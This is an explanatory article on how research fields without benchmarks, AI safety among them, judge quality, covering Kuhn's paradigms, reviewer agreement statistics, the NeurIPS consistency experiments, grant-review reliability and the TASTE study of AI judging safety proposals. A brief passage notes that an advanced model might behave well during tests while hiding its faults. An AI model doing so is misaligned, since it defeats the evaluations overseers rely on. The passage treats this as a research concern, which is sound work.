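# How research fields without accepted benchmarks judge quality and train evaluators, and what this means for AI safety in academia

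## What does it mean for a research field to have no accepted benchmark?

A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare different pieces of work. Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from data, relies heavily on benchmarks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, names ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as tests that make results publicly comparable. Many fields have no such tests, including history, most of philosophy, and large parts of AI safety research, which tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. People in these fields still have to decide which papers to publish and which projects to fund, and some of them have to learn to make those decisions well.

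Suppose a reviewer receives two papers. The first describes a new image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories, and reports that it labels 91% of a fixed set of test images correctly, where the previous best managed 90%. Anyone with the code can check this by running the program on the same images. The second paper is about a common way of training AI systems, in which people rate a system's answers and the training pushes the system towards the answers they prefer. It claims that this method will fail on future systems whose work is too difficult for people to rate, and it may support the claim with a careful argument and a small experiment on a present-day model. Those future systems do not exist yet, so nobody can run the test that would settle the question. The reviewer has to judge whether the argument holds and whether the small experiment is a fair stand-in for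 that test.

A reviewer usually judges whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and whether it matters. A benchmark helps most with correctness. If the test images have not leaked into the training data, the score shows whether the claimed performance is real. A benchmark helps a little with novelty, since a record score is new, though the idea behind it may be old. It gives almost no help with importance, because a higher score matters only if classifying those images matters. Researchers decided that it did when they adopted the benchmark, so reviewers now rarely have to think about it.

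In mathematics, correctness and novelty are easier to check than importance. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a proof, and a literature search can largely settle whether the result is new, but no software measures how much a theorem matters. Two mathematicians who accept the same proof can disagree about whether it belongs in a leading journal, so the editor has to ask people for their opinions and then decide.

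### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

A field without shared standards is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a scientific community treats as the foundation for its further work. Before Newton, students of light had no such foundation. One school thought light was particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third thought it involved something the eye gave off. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory explained best, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Writers shared no standard set of methods or phenomena, so they each started again from the foundations and argued against the other schools as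 much as they described nature.

Electricity is Kuhn's example of how a field gets out of this state. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory won over the field by explaining the jar, although it never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped re-arguing the fundamentals, took on narrower and more exacting problems, and increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the learned public. Kuhn says that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually come with a field's first paradigm, except in medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to serve an outside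 social need.

A paradigm differs from a benchmark, and a field can have one without the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains, scientists with a paradigm judge a new solution by its resemblance to an exemplar, a model piece of work that they all admire, and no set of rules can replace that perception of likeness. A benchmark gives a score and needs no exemplar. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) called artificial intelligence "a field without a paradigm", even though AI planning researchers already had benchmark problems, such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel.

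Reviewers who share criteria still need judgement. Kuhn later listed five values that scientists broadly accept when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. The list would make a reasonable review form, but two reviewers using it could still disagree about what counts as simple, how far a theory meets each criterion, and which criterion should take priority when they conflict. Importance is even harder to judge, because rival paradigms solve different problems, and so the debate between them always involves the question "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" Kuhn (1962) treats this as a question of values that cannot be settled by the ordinary criteria of research within a paradigm.

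Kuhn gives reasons to doubt that every young field moves from competing schools to a breakthrough and then to maturity. He exempted mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms he dated to prehistory, and fields like biochemistry that formed out of specialties already mature. In a 1969 postscript he also withdrew the link between maturity and a *first* paradigm. He now thought that competing schools have paradigms too, and that a field matures when it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that supplies puzzles and some assurance that a clever researcher can solve them. He added that how much a community needs to agree depends on what it does. Nineteenth-century chemists shared the practical tools that came from Dalton's atomic theory while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

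Margaret Masterman argued in a chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that Kuhn had conflated different situations. In a field with no paradigm, people collect whatever facts are easily available, and their work is hard to distinguish from philosophy. In a field with several paradigms, each technique supports real progress in its own narrow area, but definitions conflict and arguments over fundamentals continue. Masterman put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in the several-paradigm group. She also described a field in which two paradigms compete just before a revolution. The difference between having no paradigm and having several matters greatly for peer review, because where several exist, a reviewer from the author's own school can probably check a paper well. Problems start when the schools compete for the same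 money.

Some fields may also stay divided permanently. Adriaansens describes sociology as a battlefield of contending schools, where no revolution can occur and only the balance of power shifts. Kuhn's main examples come from physics and chemistry, which did converge, so they provide little evidence of how often divided fields stay divided.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Without a benchmark, people tend to rely on consensus and assume that a paper is probably good if independent experts like it. Researchers who study reviewing measure two different things here.

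Inter-rater agreement is how far independent reviewers of the same work reach the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers, each accepts 50, and their verdicts match on 70. Two people tossing coins would match on about 50. The statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

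A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correction for chance is larger when reviewers are selective. If two reviewers each accept only 10 papers in 100, they would agree by chance on about 82, mostly by rejecting the same papers. If they actually agree on 85, their kappa is only about 0.17.

Predictive validity is how well reviewers' scores forecast a later outcome. Suppose a panel scores 20 proposals, the funder pays for all of them, and five years later eight have produced a method that other groups use. If six of the eight came from the panel's top ten, the scores had some predictive value, whereas an even split between the top and bottom ten would mean they had none. Choosing which outcome to count, such as citations or practical use, still requires a judgement about what is important.

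Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In the eighteenth century almost everyone who worked on optics accepted Newton's teaching that light consists of particles. Two referees at the time would probably have agreed to reject a paper proposing that light is a wave. Young and Fresnel persuaded physicists of the wave theory in the early nineteenth century, and in the twentieth Planck, Einstein and others replaced it with photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in some ways like particles. Masterman worried about a worse case, in which scientists follow fashion and copy one another before anyone has properly examined the model they are copying. Her example was astrology, which in some ways looked like a normal science.

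The same caution applies to new tools for judging AI safety papers. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79, which is high, for an audit that applied a scoring rubric to eight papers on alignment, the part of AI safety research that aims to make systems pursue intended goals. Navaie presents this as evidence that the rubric is feasible to use. But scoring eight papers after the fact cannot establish the rubric's predictive validity, meaning whether papers with high scores hold up better than papers with low ones.

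### Is AI safety research pre-paradigmatic?

Whether AI safety has an accepted benchmark depends a good deal on the part of the field. Some work has measurable outcomes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) points to rising compliance with model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, though it judges the improvement too small for the rising stakes. The post offers intuitions rather than measurements. Other work consists of proofs. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, other mathematicians can check a theorem line by line, but the proof does not show whether the idealised agent in the theorem resembles any system that a company will build.

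Safety is hardest to benchmark for systems that do not exist yet. Alignment research, as Navaie puts it, has to show what a system will not do even under pressure, whereas ordinary AI research shows what a system can do. A score of 99.9% would be excellent in most of machine learning, but a safety claim has to rule out the failures in the remaining 0.1%. An advanced model might also behave well during a test because it is hiding its faults, which is one of several ways safety benchmarks can fail.

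Alignment research seems to make little use of independent checks, even though it has no accepted benchmark to rely on instead. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited a replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, so the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28% (the top of the 95% confidence interval), which would still be uncommon. Navaie also coded all the papers alone.

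Researchers disagree about how much of the field has to rest on forecasts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that there is too little time for trial and error before AI reaches human-level generality, with the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail at alignment many times, survive and learn. Experience will make many of today's forecasts testable if Garriga-Alonso is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, reviewers need to back the right work before a single decisive test. Other researchers build "model organisms", toy set-ups in which they can easily study misaligned behaviour, much as biologists use fruit flies.

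Some people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic use the word fairly loosely. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the agent foundations group Dovetail, notes that people often apply the word to agent foundations and to alignment generally, meaning that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. But it adds that they do broadly agree on a cluster of problems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise describes a field with a shared goal and no shared methodology. Optics before Newton had less agreement than this, because its schools did not even agree on which observations a theory had to explain.

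The agreement on problems has limits. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, and argues that members of the safety community often speak and act as though some of that research doesn't count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that subfields share words such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope. These disputes are mostly about which research is important, so a reviewer from one camp may find nothing wrong with a paper from the other and still see no reason to publish it.

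*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, makes the best-developed case against the label. It argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, never lacked a paradigm because it inherited one from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things across many neurons at once, and both switch parts off to see what changes. They also count similar findings as contributions. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the brain, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network. Sharkey criticizes the inherited paradigm, though, and thinks the subfield is now in crisis, partly because nobody has satisfactorily defined a "feature", supposedly its basic unit. Sharkey also concedes that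 the label may fit if one sees the work as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for recognition.

One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* pointed out that switching something off to see what happens is a basic method in nearly every science, which weakens the parallel with neuroscience. Another defended "pre-paradigmatic" as a useful word for having no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. A third wondered whether the dispute was only about semantics, and Sharkey was unsure whether the answer should change what researchers do.

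Which description of the field is right matters for judging quality, and Masterman's, of a field with several paradigms, seems to fit AI safety best. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) count six paradigms in the evaluation of AI systems alone, which often develop in isolation and use conflicting terms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which sets out to criticise a "dominant paradigm" of value in AI research, starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including well-known work on training models with human feedback. Those papers look a lot like Kuhn's exemplars, though researchers can cite a paper without endorsing it. So parts of AI safety research have local standards that a competent reviewer can apply, but the field lacks a common way to compare work across those parts and any way to check claims about future systems.

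Without a benchmark, someone still has to decide which work to publish or fund, and there are three main ways to do this. In peer review, researchers from the same or a nearby field assess a paper or proposal before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. They know the work, but they may also have a stake in it. In an expert network, a funder's staff, or individuals to whom the funder has given a budget, consult people they trust and then use their own judgement. This can be quick, but the decisions depend heavily on whom they know. The third way is to teach outsiders, whose careers and funding do not depend on the field, to evaluate the work. This makes the evaluators more independent, but it is an open question whether teaching can make them competent enough for others to rely on their judgements.

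## How often do expert reviewers agree?

Expert reviewers agree more often than chance, but only modestly so in most fields studied. Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organisers have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The results also show how much reviewers disagree in a field that has many benchmarks.

### Two committees, the same papers

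In the first experiment, in 2014, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference that year, had guessed 25% and 20% beforehand, so the result was roughly what they expected. Other researchers were more troubled by another way of stating it, which is that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

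Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Almost every paper had at least three reviewers on each of the two committees, plus an area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The organisers did not tell the committees that each paper had a second copy.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
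|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

To see how good or bad this is, suppose that both committees had accepted papers at random, each with probability p. They could disagree in two ways, since either committee might be the one that accepts, and each way has probability p(1 − p). The expected rate of disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p). The real committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, which gives

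2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

Committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers and the real ones disagreed on 23.0%, so reviewing removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. That fraction, 1 − 0.230/0.351 ≈ 0.34, is called kappa. Kappa for the 2014 experiment was slightly above 0.3. The results show no sign that reviewing became noisier between the two experiments, although submissions to the conference grew more than fivefold and many researchers complained that it had.

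There are reasons to adjust the 2021 figure both up and down. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The analysis counts these withdrawals as agreements, and without them kappa is about 0.31. But much of the disagreement was over close calls. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go the other way, and if disagreements involving those decisions count as agreements, the committees disagreed on only 16.0% of papers.

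The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. More worryingly, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

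The committees disagreed much more about which papers were the best. NeurIPS picks a small share of accepted papers for talks and "spotlights". Of the 882 papers, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three. This is barely better than chance, although the choice also depends on things like whether a paper will interest a broad audience. Raising the acceptance rate to about 34% would have left kappa roughly the same. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary. This should also concern funders who can support only a few applicants.

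Reviewers may agree more often about weak work than strong work, but some of that agreement is chance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because reviewers are more likely to agree on rejections by chance when most applications fail. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one of two committees rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 22.7% if the decisions had been random. A rejection was therefore informative, but less so than the raw agreement rate suggests.

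### How many reviewers would be enough?

If one reviewer is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and average their scores. How much this helps depends on the reliability of a single reviewer, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers and not from who happened to review them. Researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called the intraclass correlation. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

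R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer. (The match with the NeurIPS kappa is a coincidence, since that figure compares the decisions of whole committees.) By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating of three reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.61. Reaching 0.9 takes 18 reviewers.

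Even the average of 0.34 may be too high. Bornmann and colleagues found lower reliability in larger studies, probably because journals are more willing to publish small studies with impressive results. The average was 0.23 in a model that gave the large studies more weight.

| Number of reviewers | Reliability of the average if r = 0.34 | Reliability of the average if r = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
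| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The formula can also estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the correlation between average scores. At NeurIPS, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If each average came from three reviewers, a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.3 in both years, close to the figure for journals.

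Cortes and Lawrence arrived at a higher number. They modeled each score as the sum of the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After removing leniency, they found that shared quality and personal opinion each explained about half of the variation, which puts a single reviewer's reliability at 0.5. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But averages of three such reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, so the model seems to overstate how much reviewers agree, possibly because reviewers on the same committee discuss papers, which can pull their scores together. When the form asked whether a paper might have a major impact, the correlation between committees was only 0.27.

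The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If eighteen reviewers trained in the same school of thought share a mistake, their average score could be very reliable but wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if reviewers are going to make errors, it may be better for those errors to vary, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. This helps a field with several competing schools, since an unusual paper rejected by one set of reviewers still has a chance with the next.

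### Journals and grant funders

Journal reviewers agree no more than NeurIPS reviewers do. Bornmann and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.17 between individual reviewers' recommendations, and hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference to their agreement.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that reviewing looks unreliable mainly because people measure it with the usual form of kappa, and that alternatives such as Gwet's give a better picture. Much less of the agreement between selective committees counts as chance under Gwet's version than under Cohen's kappa, the usual form, so the same 203 disagreements at NeurIPS 2021 would give a score of about 0.65 instead of 0.34. Cohen's seems more useful to an author or funder who wants to know whether a successful proposal would succeed again, because agreeing to reject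 adds little to the score.

Experiments on grant reviewing go back further. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed a second time by mail. They used 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They concluded that a new set of equally qualified reviewers would reverse perhaps 25 to 30% of the decisions. Since half the proposals had been funded, coin tosses would have reversed 50%, so this amounts to a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5. That is somewhat better than the NeurIPS result, although the study is usually cited as evidence that funding is a lottery.

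Pier and colleagues (2018) got a much bleaker result from a detailed simulation of how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reviews proposals. UW–Madison, where Pier worked, reports that the team found no agreement between different reviewers who scored the same proposals. A result like this depends heavily on which proposals the reviewers see. If all the proposals are strong, they differ little in quality, and reliability can fall close to zero even when the reviewers are competent.

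The largest and newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders used about three and a half to five reviewers per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for "good" reliability, and reaching it would take between 8 and 14 reviewers. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes a study that put the reliability of individual reviewers at 0.80 after modelling more of the complexity of the process, but most of the estimates are nearer to 0.2.

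In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder could not have solved the problem by dropping a few erratic reviewers. Picking reviewers for their expertise did not help either. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked subject experts would agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed about 15% more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* likewise found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise did not agree more. Perhaps experts know enough to hold firm views on questions that the field has not settled.

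It is also hard to tell which reviewers are good. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people at NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of reviews. These ratings were about as inconsistent and subjective as reviewers' ratings of papers. In a randomised part of the study, they padded some reviews with useless text, such as copied instructions. The padded versions scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

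### Do young fields agree less?

Stephen Cole, who co-wrote the NSF study, argued in "The Hierarchy of the Sciences?" (1983) that physicists disagree about new work roughly as much as sociologists do, even though physics has a more settled core. The core is the fairly small body of theory and results that everyone in a field accepts and that students learn from textbooks. Cole distinguished it from the research frontier, the new work that researchers are producing now, most of which will never enter the core. Reviewers mostly judge new work, so a settled core need not make them agree, and reviewers in a young field may not agree less just because they have fewer shared theories and methods to apply.

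Several large studies are fairly consistent with this argument. Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline on agreement between journal reviewers, and cited Cole to explain the result. But their test was weak, because only 7 of their 44 estimates came from the natural sciences. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a study in which single reviewers had a reliability of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences.

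Two studies of grants did find differences between fields, but in opposite directions. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund and found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. That gap was small, at 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, or about 13% of the average disagreement.

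The two results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Hesselberg and colleagues mainly measured how far each score was from the average for that application. Reliability also depends on how much the applications differ from one another. At the Kavli Trust, one of the Norwegian funders, scores were on average 1.00 points from the application's mean, compared with 0.54 at another, the Foundation Dam. A single review was still more reliable at Kavli (0.26 against 0.18), because its reviewers spread their scores much more widely across the scale. Humanities reviewers could therefore disagree more about each proposal and still rank the proposals more consistently.

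These studies suggest that a core of settled results produces less agreement among reviewers than one might expect, though none of them compares a young field with an old one, since the humanities are old too. Such a core still helps reviewers somewhat, because a physicist can reject a paper on a perpetual-motion machine without reading very far. AI safety reviewers have fewer such results to rely on, so the evidence from older disciplines may make their task look easier than it is.

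### Agreement among AI safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) directly measured agreement within AI safety. They wanted to know how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and needed human judgements for comparison. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions with three proposals each, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four of them judged each set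 of three and reported whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement between each researcher and the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. For any two proposals that answered the same question, they checked whether both researchers preferred the same one. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

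| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The initial agreement of 53% is very low. Two reviewers with the reliability of 0.34 found for journals would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 61% of the time, if their scores followed a bell curve. But the comparison is a little unfair to the safety researchers, because the proposals they scored came from the same model, answered the same question and had passed the same selection, so they may have been similar in quality. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

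In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion did not raise agreement when they counted all judgements (53% before, 49% after). Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The rise they emphasise, from 53% to 68%, combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only the confident judgements.

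The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. The two proposals no longer had to answer the same question. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the set to 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with 77% of the resulting labels. For pairs that answered different questions, often nobody else had scored both proposals, so the estimate usually combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

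*TASTE* tested 19 AI models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the rest were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. It did very badly on the 18 pairs that answered the same question, apparently because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the instructions had told them to ignore. On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. The labels also record what experts prefer, not which projects would succeed, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*. In their own test, which scores the results of experiments, the best model beat the human experts.

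The 77% figure describes the cases that are easiest to agree on. More than four fifths of the comparisons made after discussion came from researchers who were not strongly confident, and agreement on those was no better than chance. The filter removed these comparisons, along with every pair that the confident researcher had scored less than two points apart. A funder can't filter this way because it has to decide on every application, and the hard decisions are usually between proposals of similar quality. The filter also favours the views of people who are often confident, and two of the ten researchers supplied the labels for 65 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues chose some of the filters by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data, so a new set of proposals might give a lower figure.

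Proposals that divide experts may be the most interesting ones for a young field. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably settle many of these. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Kuhn expected this last kind of disagreement between scientists who share a list of criteria. Removing this kind of disagreement from the data makes the labels more consistent, but the field would still have to decide which view to back.

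### Does discussion improve judgement?

Discussion can raise agreement because someone points out an error or because people simply give in to one another. The design of *TASTE* offers some protection against the second, because partners who merely conformed would have agreed more with each other but not with the other pair. The higher agreement among confident judgements may therefore reflect a real improvement. Discussion may also have mostly helped people find out which of their opinions deserved confidence. Someone who hears a good objection might keep the same score but stop calling it confident, which would explain why agreement rose among the confident judgements and fell among the rest. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something beyond averaging, though the samples are too small to be sure.

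At larger scale, discussion seems to do little to make reviews more consistent. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. If discussion regularly brought out a paper's real strengths and flaws, the committees should have moved closer together. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) also concluded that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

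In *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first, a form of conformity called herding. They ran a randomised trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference in the field. They took 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed and randomly divided them into two groups. For each paper in the first group, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for each paper in the second, the most negative. These requests strongly changed the order in which reviewers spoke. If reviewers had followed the first speaker, the conference would have accepted more papers from the first group, but the acceptance rates did not differ detectably.

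Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that conferences need no special measures against herding. This conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they varied only the order of speaking. Reviewers might still defer to a famous colleague or to the majority, whoever speaks first. ICML reviewers had also submitted their own reviews before the discussion began, which may partly explain why the first speaker had so little influence. The *TASTE* researchers also scored alone first, so neither study provides much evidence about panels whose members form their opinions in the meeting.

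## Do reviewers pick the work that later matters, and do they favour their own?

Testing whether reviewers are right takes longer than testing whether they agree, because researchers have to wait to see what becomes of the work. Most such studies count citations. They suggest that reviewers' scores predict later impact to some extent, but not well enough to help much in choosing between two good proposals. Reviewers may also favour research like their own, which is hard to fix because they often know the most about that research.

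### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the submissions had received. They put citations on a log scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average score and later citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

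Other questions on the review form predicted the citations of accepted papers a little better. Reviewers' answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects clear writing, which makes a paper easier to review and more likely to be cited.

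The low correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers is partly due to range restriction, which makes scores look less useful once the low-scoring work is gone. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, and scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with success if it funded them all. It actually funds the 200 with the best scores. Those scores are all fairly similar, so the differences in how the projects turn out come mostly from things the reviewers couldn't see. If scores and success follow bell curves, the correlation among the funded projects is

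r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation among all the proposals, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the funded proposals divided by the standard deviation among all of them. For the top fifth, u is about 0.47, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.26, even though the reviewers are exactly as good as before.

NeurIPS accepted roughly the top quarter of papers. If scores had been equally informative across the whole range, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual figure was 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.10. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers therefore explains part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05, and chance could explain most of the rest. Reviewers may plausibly be worse at judging strong papers, but these data don't establish it.

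Range restriction may make reviewers look worse at prediction than they are. But scores that sort all the applications fairly well can still be nearly useless to a funder choosing among those near the funding line.

### Grants and medical journals

The largest studies of whether review scores predict later results use NIH grants, and they seem to contradict each other. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps scientists produce papers. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 as the best score. Among applicants with similar records whose proposals went to the same committee in the same year, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

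Most of the difference in citations remained after Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' records, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding scientists with impressive CVs. Before the adjustment, the difference was about 20%. A score 10 points worse also went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, and the link was strongest among the best-scored grants. Cortes and Lawrence found the opposite at NeurIPS.

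Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a pair made up of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. They suggest that reviewers could just identify the top 20% of applications, and the NIH could then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities.

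The two results are more compatible than they sound. Citations per grant vary widely, with an average of 291 and a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's data, so average citations can differ substantially between high and low scores even if scores explain little of the variation. In the group that Fang and colleagues studied, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, or about 96 for a 10-point gap. A rough calculation from Li and Agha's figures suggests that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in their full sample too. A reviewer comparing two good proposals should therefore put little weight on a small difference in score, but a funder that makes thousands of grants still benefits from using scores.

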